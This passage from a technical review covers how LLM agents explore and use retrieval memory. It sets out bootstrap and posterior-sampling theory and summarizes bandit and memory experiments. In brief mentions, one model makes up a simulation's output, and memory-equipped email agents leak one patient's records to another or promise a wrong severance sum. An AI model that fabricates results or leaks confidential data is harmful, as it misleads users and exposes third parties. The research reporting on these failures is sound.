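The agent can also explore by resampling its own record, a method called the bootstrap. For a remedy with 24 tries, it draws 24 results from that remedy's record with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It averages them, does the same for the other remedy and picks the one with the higher average. With 12 successes in 24 tries, the resampled average has a standard deviation of 0.10, almost the same as the posterior's. Resampling can therefore replace a draw from the posterior, which is why Liu and colleagues suggested the bootstrap as an approximation for RAFA.

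The basic version can fail badly when an arm has few results. If the best arm fails on its first try, every resample of its record also averages zero, and the agent may never try it again. Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues (2018), in *Garbage In, Reward Out*, prove that with two arms this leads to regret of at least

½ × (1 − μ*) × Δ × (T − 1),

where Δ is the difference between the arms' success rates. With rates of 0.8 and 0.5, this is about 300 successes over 10,000 tasks. Starting with three tries of each arm lowers the bound to about 12, but it still grows linearly.

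*Bootstrapped Thompson Sampling and Deep Exploration* (Osband and Van Roy, 2015) shows that adding the right artificial results solves the problem by making the bootstrap identical to posterior sampling for success-or-failure rewards. For a flat prior, the agent adds one artificial success and one artificial failure to each arm's record. It then draws a random weight for every entry from an exponential distribution and computes the weighted share of successes. For the 24 cache clears, this share follows the Beta(13, 13) distribution, which is the full posterior, so the usual regret guarantees apply.

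One simulation used an arm that always gave a reward of 0.01 and another that gave a reward of 1 on 2 percent of tries and 0 otherwise. The second arm's average reward is twice as high, but without artificial data the agent has at least a 98 percent chance of never learning this. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes a related method that adds a random draw from the prior. This draw drives exploration early, and resampling supplies most of the randomness later.

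Kveton and colleagues instead keep adding artificial results as the record grows. With one made-up success and one made-up failure for every real result, an arm with a true rate of 0.8 appears to have a rate of 0.6, while an arm at 0.5 stays at 0.5. The estimates are biased, but their order is right, and the extra randomness gives arms with unlucky results more chances. They prove that regret grows only with log T. But artificial rewards can lead to high regret in practice. In the eight-arm problem from the table, a related method had a regret of 216.5, about twice that of posterior sampling.

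So fetching memories at random doesn't guarantee that a retrieval system will explore. If the store holds only failures for a remedy, every random selection will contain only failures for it. A language model's general knowledge might substitute for the artificial data, but none of these proofs covers that.

### Running totals that lose nothing

For success-or-failure rewards, the agent doesn't need to keep individual results. The posterior for each remedy depends only on its numbers of successes and failures, so these counts are a sufficient statistic. With two remedies, four counts can replace a history of any length, and each new result adds 1 to one of them. The counts give the same posterior as the full history, so the regret theorems for posterior sampling apply unchanged.

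A similar method works when the reward is a weighted sum of known features plus normally distributed noise. Suppose the agent wants to predict how many minutes a remedy saves. It describes each build by a list x, whose first entry is always 1 and whose second is 1 for Windows and 0 for Linux. For each remedy, the agent keeps a matrix and a vector:

A = Σ x xᵀ and b = Σ r x, adding over all past uses of the remedy,

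where r is the number of minutes saved. If the noise has a variance of 1 and the prior for each weight is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the posterior for the weights is normal with mean (I + A)⁻¹b and covariance (I + A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix.

Suppose the remedy saved 2 minutes on one Linux build, and 5 and 7 minutes on two Windows builds. Then A has rows (3, 2) and (2, 2), and b is (14, 12). The posterior mean of the weights is (2.25, 2.5), so the agent expects the remedy to save 2.25 minutes on Linux and 4.75 on Windows. With 20 features, the matrix and vector hold 230 distinct numbers per remedy, however long the history is.

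By the Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem, under regularity conditions, a sufficient statistic of fixed size exists only for exponential families, such as the normal and Poisson distributions. A statistic is also sufficient only relative to a model. If the agent keeps one pair of counts for all builds and later learns that Linux and Windows builds have different success rates, it can't split the counts by operating system without the raw history.

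### Summaries that lose a little

An approximate information state is a summary that isn't exactly sufficient but comes with a limit on how much it can cost the agent. It must meet two conditions, whatever the history and whichever action the agent takes next:

- The reward predicted from the summary is within ε of the reward predicted from the full history.
- The summary also predicts what the next summary will be, and its probabilities differ from those based on the full history by at most δ, measured in total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event.

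The second condition is needed because the agent must be able to update its summary. Suppose its notes contain only the sentence "Clearing the cache works half the time." This predicts the next result well, but if the next attempt fails, the agent can't tell how much to change its estimate. The posterior mean should fall from 0.50 to 0.40 if the note was based on one success in two tries, but it should barely move if the note was based on 100 successes in 200 tries.

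If the agent follows the policy that looks best from its summary, its loss compared with the best possible use of the full history is at most

2 × (ε + γδS) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the weight on a reward one step later and S is the difference between the highest and lowest values that the summary-based plan assigns to any summary. The error today is at most ε, plus the discounted effect of mispredicting the next summary. These errors add up over time, which gives the factor 1/(1 − γ). The factor of 2 arises because the agent may overestimate its chosen policy and underestimate the best one.

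The bound can be large even when the summary is good. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.01, S can be as high as 10, and the bound allows a loss of up to 2 out of a maximum total reward of 10. Nine tenths of that loss comes from δ. Top-k retrieval may do especially badly on δ, because tomorrow's retrieved set depends on entries that tonight's left out, so two stores that produce the same prompt tonight can produce very different prompts tomorrow.

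### Why text is hard to summarize safely

The counts work because the agent knows in advance that it is uncertain about two success rates. But an agent that handles open-ended requests has no complete list of what it might need to know. A rule against calling the production database may have no effect on its predictions for months before it matters, and during that time a summary that omits the rule will look harmless.

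Counting also requires a rule for which events are the same. Two different commands may both pin a library, and two identical error messages may have different causes. If the rule groups them wrongly, the totals will be accurate counts of the wrong sets of events. Outcomes can be ambiguous too, since a passing build doesn't show whether the agent fixed the fault or hid it. Some agents keep counts beside their memory store, which works best for actions that recur in a recognizable form.

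The conditions for an approximate information state suggest a way to test a written summary, such as the description of known and unknown facts in Arumugam and Griffiths's agent. A developer could compare the predictions a model makes from the summary with those it makes from the full log, including its predictions of the next summary. This is practical only when the log fits in the context window, and a summary that passes the test on today's tasks can still lack details that later tasks need.

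### Convergence with an episodic memory

Wang (2025), in *Memento 2*, provides convergence proofs for an agent that learns by storing and retrieving past cases. Each case records a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation. The agent retrieves one case c for the current situation, and a language model with fixed weights chooses an action after reading it. The probability of retrieving a case is proportional to

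(similarity of c to the current situation) × exp(Q(c)/α),

where Q(c) is the learned value of retrieving that case in the current situation and α controls how much randomness remains. If two cases are equally similar, have values of 0.8 and 0.5, and α = 0.1, the agent retrieves the first about 95 percent of the time. There is also an empty case, which lets the model act on its own knowledge.

Wang's first theorem covers a fixed memory. If the agent alternates between estimating the values and updating the retrieval rule, the rule converges to the best one for an objective that combines reward with a penalty for departing from similarity. The second theorem covers a memory that changes much more slowly than the values and the rule. The rule then stays close to the best one for the current memory. This theorem also assumes that the memory stays bounded and its contents eventually settle.

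The strongest result concerns how well the agent performs in the environment. It relies on the coverage radius r, the largest distance from any possible situation to the nearest stored case. When the agent retrieves the nearest case, apart from occasional errors, its loss compared with the optimal policy is at most

2R × (ε(r) + δ) / (1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest possible size of a reward and δ is now the probability of failing to retrieve a close enough case. The function ε(r) limits how far the model's choice of action can be from optimal after it reads a case within distance r. If r and δ both shrink to zero as the memory grows, the agent's performance approaches the optimum. With γ = 0.9, the bound says something useful only when ε(r) + δ is below 0.1, because above that it exceeds the largest possible loss.

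Wang assumes that the memory will eventually cover every situation but doesn't prove that the agent's own behavior will achieve this. An agent that avoids a type of task after a bad start may never store the cases it needs. Coverage may also conflict with the bounded memory in the second theorem, because a finite set of cases can't come arbitrarily close to every one of infinitely many situations.

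The assumption about the model is even more demanding. Any sufficiently similar case must lead the model to a nearly optimal action, whatever action and outcome the case records. The choice between the two remedies involves only one situation, so a single stored repair reduces the coverage radius to zero. The model must then choose pinning after reading about one cache clear, whether it succeeded or failed. No model could do this reliably without already knowing which remedy is better. The assumption is more plausible when one similar case reveals the solution, as when a stored bug fix also works on a new bug. It doesn't cover the harder problem of learning which action is best from many noisy outcomes. None of the three results limits how much reward the agent loses before it converges.

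## Bandit experiments that vary the history a language model sees

An ideal bandit agent needs only the counts of successes and failures for each arm, but language models may use these counts badly. Bandit experiments can show where the models go wrong, because the experimenter knows which arm is best and controls what the prompt contains.

### Raw histories and running totals

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a bandit with five arms. The best arm succeeded 60 percent of the time and the other four 40 percent. The prompt contained the whole history, either as a raw list of rounds or as the number of tries and average reward for each arm. Both forms give the same posterior, so any difference in behavior comes from how the model uses the evidence.

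Most versions of the prompt led to what Krishnamurthy and colleagues call suffix failures, in which the model never picks the best arm again after some early round. As with the hot stove effect, running the agent for longer is unlikely to help. The table shows the share of 100-round runs in which GPT-4 never picked the best arm in the second half, and how often it picked the arm with the highest average so far. Each GPT-4 row covers only ten runs.

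| Agent | Runs that never picked the best arm in rounds 51–100 | Rounds in which it picked the highest average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, raw history | 50% | 52% |
| GPT-4, summarized history | 60% | 99% |
| GPT-4, summary, hint to explore, request to reason | 30% | 93% |
| The same, with a second reminder to reason | 0% | 69% |
| Posterior sampling | 1% | 62% |
| Greedy algorithm | 48% | 100% |

The summary alone did not help GPT-4 explore. It read the averages correctly but almost always chose the option with the highest one, so its behavior was nearly identical to the greedy algorithm's. It explored well only when the prompt also included a hint that it needed to explore and two reminders to reason step by step.

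Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested whether that successful prompt needed the summary by replacing the summary with the raw history and running each version 40 times for 200 rounds. The raw version had suffix failures in 12 percent of runs (about five) and the summarized version in 3 percent (about one). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The typical run with the raw history earned slightly more than the typical run with the summary. Most raw-history runs settled on the best arm quickly, but a few abandoned it and never returned to it, so average reward over a short run can hide the failure.

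GPT-4 made the opposite mistake when the prompt asked for a probability for each arm instead of a single choice. It never abandoned the best arm, but it kept trying the bad arms too often.

The source of the history also affected the model's choices. In a smaller experiment, GPT-3.5 read 30-round histories produced by different algorithms and chose the next arm. With one prompt, it picked the arm with the highest average reward 50 percent of the time when the history came from random choices, and 84 percent when it came from UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard algorithm that gives rarely tried arms a bonus. UCB's own choices varied similarly with the source of the history, so a single decision is weak evidence of whether an agent explores too much or too little.

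These models all date from 2023, and newer ones can do better, at least on easier problems. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) used three arms with noise-free rewards and gave the model a summary of the average rewards. When the arms had meaningless names, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the same regret as UCB.

### Successes only, and a random tenth of them

Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, varied which past interactions the model saw. They turned a text classification task into a bandit in which each round presents a new message from a bank customer. The model has to name the customer's intent, such as "declined transfer", and then learns only whether its answer was right. There are 77 possible labels, and the prompt doesn't list them. Over 10,000 rounds, the agent used one of three histories:

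- every past message, with the model's answer and whether it was right
- only the messages it had answered correctly
- a random sample of those successes, in which each had a 10 percent chance of inclusion, drawn afresh for every message

The table gives accuracy on 500 separate test messages at the start and end, and the number of mistakes during the run.

| History in the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy | Qwen mistakes | Llama 3.1 8B accuracy | Llama mistakes |
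|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 6.4% → 17.4% | 8,265 | 17.2% → 10.4% | 8,755 |
| Successes only | 7.0% → 57.2% | 4,433 | 15.2% → 64.8% | 4,358 |
| Random tenth of successes | 6.2% → 72.2% | 4,274 | 17.2% → 66.0% | 4,613 |

With the full history in the prompt, Qwen improved little and Llama ended up less accurate than it started. Both outcome-filtered histories led to much higher accuracy, 14 to 29 percentage points below what the models reached with a prompt full of correctly labeled examples.

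The final accuracies overstate the advantage of the random tenth. Qwen finished 15 points higher with it than with all the successes, but made only 4 percent fewer mistakes over the whole run, and Llama made more mistakes with the random tenth. Accuracy improved more steadily with the random tenth than with all the successes, where it tended to dip suddenly and recover, so the result at any one moment depends partly on luck.

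The first history was also complete only until it filled the context window, at about 1,670 interactions. After that the oldest ones dropped out, so for most of the run the model saw only recent rounds. The random tenth drew on the entire past but was still shorter, with about 570 entries for Qwen by the end. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of filtering with the effects of the history's length and the age of its entries.

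### Separating the filter from the randomness

A further experiment by Monea and colleagues applied the random sampling to failures as well as successes. These are Llama's final accuracies on the banking task:

| | All that fit in the window | Random tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Successes and failures | 18.4% | 45.8% |
| Successes only | 64.8% | 66.0% |

Removing the failures raised accuracy by 46 points without sampling and by 20 points with it. Sampling raised accuracy by 27 points when failures were present, but by only 1 point when they were removed. The pattern was the same on a second task with 150 labels, where sampling raised accuracy by 41 points with failures and lowered it by 2 points without them.

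The top right cell is a uniform subsample of the history, and the cell below it is a sample selected by outcome. An ideal reader would do at least as well with the whole history as with either sample. Llama did worst with the fullest history, so its main problem was that it used the history poorly, and the filter reduced the harm from this.

Randomness still helps after the failures are removed. The left column used a temperature of 2.0 and the right column used 1.0. Temperature controls how random the model's answers are, so the bottom row compares two sources of randomness. When the prompt held all the successes and the temperature was low, accuracy leveled off early. Keeping every success at a temperature of 1.0 also worked worse than sampling them. The model needs some variation to produce labels it hasn't tried, and either a higher temperature or a changing prompt can supply it. The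 bootstrap gets similar variation by resampling the record.

The sample has to keep changing, though. To save computation, Monea and colleagues tried keeping eight lists of past successes, picking one at random for each message and adding new successes to random lists. Llama did almost as well as before. With Phi-3.5-mini, a smaller model, a single label came to dominate one list, and the model began giving that label whenever it saw the list. Some of those answers were right, so they were added to other lists, and the bias spread until accuracy collapsed. Phi could learn with 32 or more lists. A retrieval rule that returns the same entries for the same query is more like these reused lists than the fresh samples.

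### When hiding failures helps

The filter that reversed the ranking of the two build remedies also helped Qwen and Llama, so a biased memory is not always harmful. Two features of the banking task explain most of the difference.

First, its feedback was never wrong, so each stored success was a correctly labeled example that the missing failures could not have contradicted. But a stored success for a build remedy shows only that the remedy worked once, and an agent needs the failures to learn how often it works.

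Second, the thousands of failures that the filter discarded carried very little information. If all 77 labels are equally likely for a message, a correct answer identifies the label and gives 6.3 bits, while a wrong answer rules out one label and gives about 0.02 bits.

The filter would be riskier with unreliable feedback. If one verdict in ten were wrong, roughly 35 percent of the entries marked as successes would have the wrong label at the start, when Llama was right about 17 percent of the time. The filter would also keep later failures that might expose these errors out of the prompt. Monea and colleagues flipped a tenth of the verdicts, but only when the history included failures. Llama still learned from a random tenth of that history, reaching 39.4 percent on the banking task.

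The models may have copied the wrong answers they saw. Llama reached 21.4 percent when a random tenth of the history contained only failures, compared with 30.8 percent when it saw a random tenth of all its answers without verdicts. The models also had to answer without first reasoning in writing, and Monea and colleagues suggest that models might learn from mistakes if they could reason about them. Their models date from 2024, and larger versions of Qwen2.5 reached higher accuracies under the same two success-only histories. A current reasoning model can probably make better use of a failure. If so, hiding failures would help less and would still do harm in noisy tasks.

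### A written posterior

Arumugam and Griffiths tested their agent, which maintains a written description of its current knowledge, against agents that read a sample of their raw history. One test used a combination lock with 720 possible codes, each made of three different digits. The agent had eight attempts, and after each digit, feedback showed whether that digit was in the right place, elsewhere in the code or absent.

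Almost all the evidence here comes from failed guesses. For example, if the first guess shows that three digits are absent, 210 codes remain. A filter that kept only successful guesses would leave the prompt empty until the lock opened.

The agents with raw histories included each past attempt with a probability of 1, 0.5 or 0.1. All agents used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in 20 runs each. Lower probabilities led to more regret, the opposite of sampling's effect on Qwen in the banking task. After five attempts, an agent that includes each one with probability 0.1 sees none of them 59 percent of the time, so it can easily repeat a guess it has already ruled out. Each attempt in the lock task may hold a clue that no other attempt repeats, whereas the banking history held thousands of overlapping examples, so losing nine in ten did little harm.

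The agent with the written posterior did best, as it also did in Wordle, a game of guessing a five-letter word from similar clues. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 improved every agent in Wordle, but the best raw-history or reflection agent using it had no statistically significant advantage over the written-posterior agent using GPT-4o.

On the same five-armed bandit that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used, the written posterior worked as a sufficient statistic. The prompt described the prior for each arm as a Beta(1, 1) distribution, and the updating model then kept counts of successes and failures without further instruction. The next step, in which a second call to the model drew a plausible environment from those counts, was less reliable. At temperatures up to 1, the model often drew an environment in which the arm with the most successes so far was also the best, so the agent behaved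 almost greedily. At a temperature of 1.2, the draws varied more, and over 100 rounds the agent had less regret than exact posterior sampling. This result comes from only 20 short runs, so it doesn't show that the draws follow the posterior. Arumugam and Griffiths expected the greedy tendency to cause linear regret over longer runs.

A written posterior can also omit the true hypothesis from the start. In a simulated customer service task, GPT-4o listed possible causes of a customer's problem and gave each a probability. The real cause was sometimes missing from the list, and the agent had no procedure for adding it. The agent did far better than the comparison agents only when the experimenters made sure the list included the real cause, without marking it as correct.

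Keeping the description accurate becomes harder as the environment grows. Arumugam and Griffiths used a simulated river in which swimming downstream immediately earns a tiny reward, while reaching the far end upstream earns 200 times as much but takes repeated attempts against the current. GPT-4o struggled to track the many transition counts. The newer o1-mini tracked them on a river with three positions and matched ordinary posterior sampling, but had trouble planning on a longer river. An agent that read its whole raw history settled for the tiny reward in 60 percent of runs. Switching that agent to o1-mini made it worse, so a better model did not make up for lacking an exploration method.

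### The pull of action names

A language model usually has a non-flat prior over actions, based on their names alone. Austin and colleagues measured how strongly such priors affect exploration in OLMo-3.1-32B, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

Their three arms gave average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. The most attractive name, such as "Highest" or "Productive Grassland", went to the best arm in the helpful condition and to the worst arm in the misleading condition. In a control condition, the names were random strings of letters and digits. The table gives regret without noise, on a scale where 0 means always choosing the best arm and 1 means always choosing the worst. UCB, which ignores names, had a regret of 0.15.

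| Model and scenario | Type of name | Random strings | Helpful names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, explicit bandit | Rank, such as "Highest" | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, recommending clothes | Rank | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, choosing a field to farm | Description of the field | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, recommending clothes | Description of the item | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

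OLMo's score of 1.00 means that it chose the worst arm on every turn of every run. The arm called "Highest" kept returning 25, and OLMo never tried another arm, so it never saw a reward that contradicted the name. This is the kind of self-confirming equilibrium that Fudenberg and colleagues describe. No retrieval rule could have corrected the choice, because the complete history contained no evidence against it.

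Action names can be useful evidence. Helpful names let models beat UCB, and an agent repairing a build should know without trying it that deleting the repository is a bad idea. But a memory store may contain evidence against an attractive action that the retrieval rule doesn't fetch, and the agent may then choose that action because of its name.

The names did not sway Gemini's choices in the farming task, but they did when it had to match clothes to a customer's tastes and climate. This suggests that names may matter more in harder tasks. Each condition had only ten runs, and all three models are much weaker than the best available in late 2026.

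Warning the models that names might be misleading increased exploration slightly. Adding a direct instruction to explore increased it much more. Both changes usually lowered regret when the names were misleading and raised it when they were helpful, though the size of the effect varied widely.

The sign of the reward also mattered. When Austin and colleagues subtracted 100 from every reward, making them all negative without changing the differences between the arms, models explored more. Qwen and OLMo seemed to treat a first reward above zero as good enough. An agent might therefore explore more if its memories recorded minutes lost instead of minutes saved.

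### Whether current models' beliefs match the posterior

A model can choose badly even when its beliefs are right, so some experiments have the model state its beliefs directly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* gave models the results of experiments on an unknown protein and asked how likely it was to belong to each of eight invented classes. The prompt included the prior and the exact probability distributions from which the results were drawn. Without reasoning, all five models ended up giving the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal agent would. The three models with a reasoning mode came close to the exact posterior when they used it, and their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

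In a harder version, no simple formula gives the posterior. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but had no way to run one, so it made up the output. Once it could execute code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal agent.

The same study found that models often gave inconsistent probabilities when asked about related events in separate conversations. For most models and types of inconsistency, this happened in more than half of the cases. When the questions were in the same conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent in 10 percent of cases, and Gemma-4-31B-it in one case out of 30. An agent that rebuilds its beliefs from a new retrieved set for every task is closer to a model answering in separate conversations. A stored record of its beliefs, such as a written posterior, would give it something to stay consistent with.

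Models do worse when they have to infer how the evidence came about. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) tested versions of Qwen, Mistral and OLMo in small poker games, where a player has to judge the opponent's hidden card from the opponent's bets. The models' stated beliefs differed from the correct posterior for equilibrium play by 0.25 to 0.29 in total variation distance. An agent that never updated its beliefs would have been closer, at 0.17 to 0.23. To learn from a bet, a player has to consider which cards would have led to it, and a model reading a retrieved memory likewise has to consider which other memories the retrieval rule would have returned.

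### Telling a model how its evidence was selected

The simplest remedy may be to describe the selection in the prompt. The closest test is *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026), in which Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models proposed hypotheses about what makes a neural network accurate. The hypotheses could be checked against NAS-Bench-201, a large table of network designs with known results.

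Looking at evidence first made Sonnet's hypotheses less accurate. When it proposed them from general knowledge, 79 percent were true, compared with 45 percent when it first measured the effect of some design changes. Each measurement changed one feature of a single starting design, and the effect often depended on the peculiarities of that design. In 37 percent of its hypotheses, Sonnet followed such a measurement over its own earlier judgment, and only 25 to 30 percent of those hypotheses were true. Opus did this in 5 percent of its hypotheses.

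When told, truthfully, that each result came from a single starting design, Sonnet relied on the conflicting measurements as much as before. On a different benchmark, Sonnet trusted conflicting results more after the experimenters removed a statement from the prompt that each result came from one training run with one random seed. Sonnet therefore seems to discount evidence described as noisy, but not evidence described as unrepresentative. This explanation is tentative because two of the four predictions for this follow-up missed their thresholds.

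Telling Sonnet what to do worked better than giving it the description. When the prompt asked for only those hypotheses that Sonnet's own knowledge also supported, the share that were true rose from 44 to 60 percent, still well below the share it achieved without measuring anything. An instruction also changed the result in Kobayashi and colleagues' experiment with hospital records.

People also neglect evidence they don't see. *What you see* compared two groups that had the same information about a series of numbers. One group saw all of them on the screen, while the other saw only some and had to infer the rest. People in the second group tended to end with estimates that were too high if their first number was above 100 and too low if it was below 100.

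The same design would suit language models, because it keeps the information constant and changes only whether the model must infer some of it. One prompt could list all 100 tries of a remedy, with 60 successes and 40 failures. Another could show the 60 successes and only 10 of the failures, and state that the remedy was tried 100 times and that the retrieval rule never drops a success. A model that uses this statement should estimate a success rate of about 0.60 from either prompt, while one that ignores it would estimate about 0.86 from the second.

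## Experiments on agents with retrieval memory

In the bandit experiments, the experimenters chose the history the model saw. An agent with a memory store partly shapes the history it sees, because it acts on the runs it retrieves and then stores the results for later tasks. Experiments on longer tasks can show whether this loop helps or harms the agent, though most change several things at once.

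### Agents that repeat their records

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran three agents on 1,200 to 2,400 tasks each. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path for the next three seconds, and one identified attacks from network traffic. The agents used GPT-4o-mini in most experiments. For each task, they retrieved the one to four past runs with the most similar inputs.

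Xiong and colleagues' main finding, which they call experience-following, is that when the current input closely resembles a retrieved one, the agent's output tends to resemble the retrieved output. They call this correlation strong, but they show it only as running averages of input and output similarity over each run and give no coefficient. The correlation alone is weak evidence of copying, since similar tasks often have similar right answers. Both averages can also rise together because a growing store contains closer matches.

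A second experiment isolates the effect of errors in the records. The driving agent retrieved the same past runs, but Xiong and colleagues replaced each stored path with the correct one. The agent immediately did better. When it stored every run, the gap between the agent with corrected records and the one without kept widening, which suggests that errors in the stored runs caused new errors, which were then stored too.

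The agents did much better when they stored only good runs. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right. All versions of an agent started with the same 100 or 180 records.

| Runs added to the store | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those that a language model judged good | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
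| Those that matched the answer key | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Selecting by outcome helps here for the same reason as in the banking task, where each success was a correct example to imitate. As Xiong and colleagues describe it, a record contains only a task and an output, so an agent that stored everything wasn't told which examples were failures. On the hospital task, about seven in eight of the runs that agent added were wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't show that agents do better without failures that are labeled as failures. A deployed agent also has no answer key, and the driving agent did worse when the language model's judgments determined which runs to add than when it added none.

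Deleting records helped under the same condition. One rule removed any record that the agent had retrieved at least five times with poor average results, a crude estimate of the record's value. When results were scored against the answer key, accuracy rose from 38.9 to 42.7 percent on hospital records and from 63.3 to 67.7 percent on network attacks. When a language model scored the results, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7 to 53.1 percent. A simpler rule, which deleted records that the agent had rarely or never retrieved in recent tasks, cut the hospital store from 1,012 records to 302 with no loss of accuracy.

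### Wrong lessons that return after deletion

Many agents store lessons inferred from their runs as well as the runs themselves. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared four designs. The first stores raw records of past runs, the second stores lessons, and the third stores both. The fourth, which the paper proposes, also stores only raw records, but it writes a lesson for the current task when that seems useful and discards it afterward.

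Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, with a test on unseen tasks after each round. The tasks came from ALFWorld, WebShop (a simulated online shop), and ScienceWorld (a text simulation of elementary-school science). The table gives the final success rate in percent, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Memory | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B-it | All three models |
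|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 44.5 | 53.4 | 40.6 |
| Raw records | 35.6 | 59.6 | 65.2 | 53.5 |
| Lessons | 33.0 | 52.3 | 61.6 | 49.0 |
| Records and lessons | 25.3 | 55.1 | 67.6 | 49.3 |
| Records and temporary lessons | 43.9 | 67.5 | 68.2 | 59.9 |

On average, every kind of memory beat having none, despite the paper's title. Adding stored lessons to raw records lowered performance overall. Llama dropped 10 percentage points and Qwen nearly 5, while Gemma gained 2. More capable models may be better at ignoring a bad lesson, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

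Wang and colleagues explain the harm by a process they call error reproduction. In the build-repair example, it could work like this:

1. The agent reads a few repairs in which clearing the cache came before a successful build, and stores the lesson "After a timeout, always clear the cache first."
2. It retrieves the lesson at later timeouts and follows it. About half of the builds pass.
3. The new records all begin with a cache clear, and none shows what pinning the library would have done.
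4. The agent reads the successful records and infers the same lesson again, now with more cases that seem to support it.

Deleting the original lesson after step 3 doesn't help, because the records it shaped are still in the store. The records are accurate. A posterior based on all of them would stay wide for pinning the library, because the agent has hardly tried it, but the written lesson leaves out this uncertainty.

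The best evidence against stored lessons comes from a test comparing agents that kept lessons with agents that used them in the same way but then discarded them. Discarding lessons raised Llama's success rate on ALFWorld from 26.7 to 54.7 percent, and Qwen's from 92.7 to 96.0 percent. On WebShop, the gains were 12 points for Llama and 7 for Qwen. The comparison isolates the effect of keeping lessons, but it doesn't show how much of the harm came from retrieving a bad lesson again and how much from inferring it anew.

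The direct evidence for reproduction is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson if tasks that retrieved it had a success rate at least 5 points lower than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings they checked, lessons descended from flagged ones were more likely to be flagged, by as much as 55 points. But a lesson about a hard type of task would be flagged even if it were sound, and so would its descendants. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison can't show cause.

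A further test used lessons written in advance for 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Qwen solved 23 percent of the tasks with no lessons, 40 percent with correct ones and 20 percent with wrong ones. It solved only one fewer task with wrong lessons than with none, so a single exposure to bad advice may do little damage compared with many rounds of reuse.

The proposed design also has to decide how to use its records for each task. It can show them to the model directly, or have the model extract patterns from successes, a strategy from successes, or warnings from failures. It looks up the ten most similar past tasks and scores each option by

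score = average reward + c × √(log N / n),

where the average gives more weight to similar and recent tasks, N is the number of tasks it looked up, n is how many of them used the option, and c sets the size of the bonus. The formula resembles UCB, but Wang and colleagues state that it "carries no confidence-bound or regret guarantee for weighted, nonstationary observations". Their statement concerns the choice among the four options, and they offer no guarantee for the retrieval of records either.

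The guarantee is missing partly because N never exceeds ten. In standard UCB, N counts all past tries, so the bonus for a neglected option keeps growing until the agent tries it again. With N capped, the bonus stops growing, so the agent compensates by picking an option at random in a tenth of tasks. This keeps every option in use but would make regret grow linearly in a stable environment.

### Memories from unrelated situations

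A retrieved memory can change a decision even when it is irrelevant to that decision. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models professional tasks along with memories about the user's private life. One scenario tested whether memories describing a user who skims novels would lead the model to choose a quick validation of the data over a comprehensive one when merging a large product catalog.

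The experiment compared these memories with equally long and detailed ones that contained no such preference. With the neutral memories, models changed 5 to 12 percent of the critical settings to a worse value than they chose without any memory. With the biased memories, they did so for 38 to 83 percent. The task and the tool were also the same, so the difference can be attributed to the content of the memories.

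However, these rates are worst cases, because a language model rewrote each of the 105 scenarios over several attempts to make GPT-5.2 drift as much as possible. When Dabas and colleagues swapped in memories written for a different scenario with the same kind of bias, 85 percent of the original effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 41 percent in GPT-5.4. Part of the effect therefore came from wording that the memories shared with the tool's settings.

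The drift persisted when three common memory systems selected what to store and retrieve. These systems often removed the personal context when they stored a preference, so a remark about novels could be retrieved as a general instruction to be quick. An agent that follows this instruction makes the same mistake as one that applies a lesson about clearing caches on Linux to Windows. Selecting memories by similarity is safe only if the agent can tell which situations they apply to, and it can't do that if the system didn't store the context.

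### Risk as the store grows

An agent may behave worse over time because its memory has grown or because its tasks have become harder. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) show how easily these two causes can be confused. They ran an email agent on a mailbox from Enron, the energy company, over the months before its collapse. Violations such as leaks of confidential information accumulated whether or not the agent had a memory, because the emails became more sensitive.

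To separate the causes, Al-Tawaha and colleagues saved a copy of the agent's memory after every 200 interactions and tested each copy on the same 40 requests, without letting the agent store the results. They counted a violation only if the agent behaved safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to a retrieved entry. In two simulated offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, the violation rate rose to 30–50 percent for memory systems that search all past interactions by similarity. It stayed at about 10–20 percent for a system that keeps only recent interactions.

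These rates are also higher than an ordinary user would see, because the experiment used requests that had caused violations in a trial run. A random set of requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The count also leaves out cases in which memory prevented a violation.

Many of the violations were leaks, such as using one patient's records to answer another patient. Others were mistakes in using evidence. In one case, the agent used an old postal address from memory even though the current email thread corrected it. In another, a summary merged two employees' severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 into a range, and the agent promised a third employee £20,000. Memory systems that often retrieved summaries tended to have higher violation rates than those that retrieved the original text.

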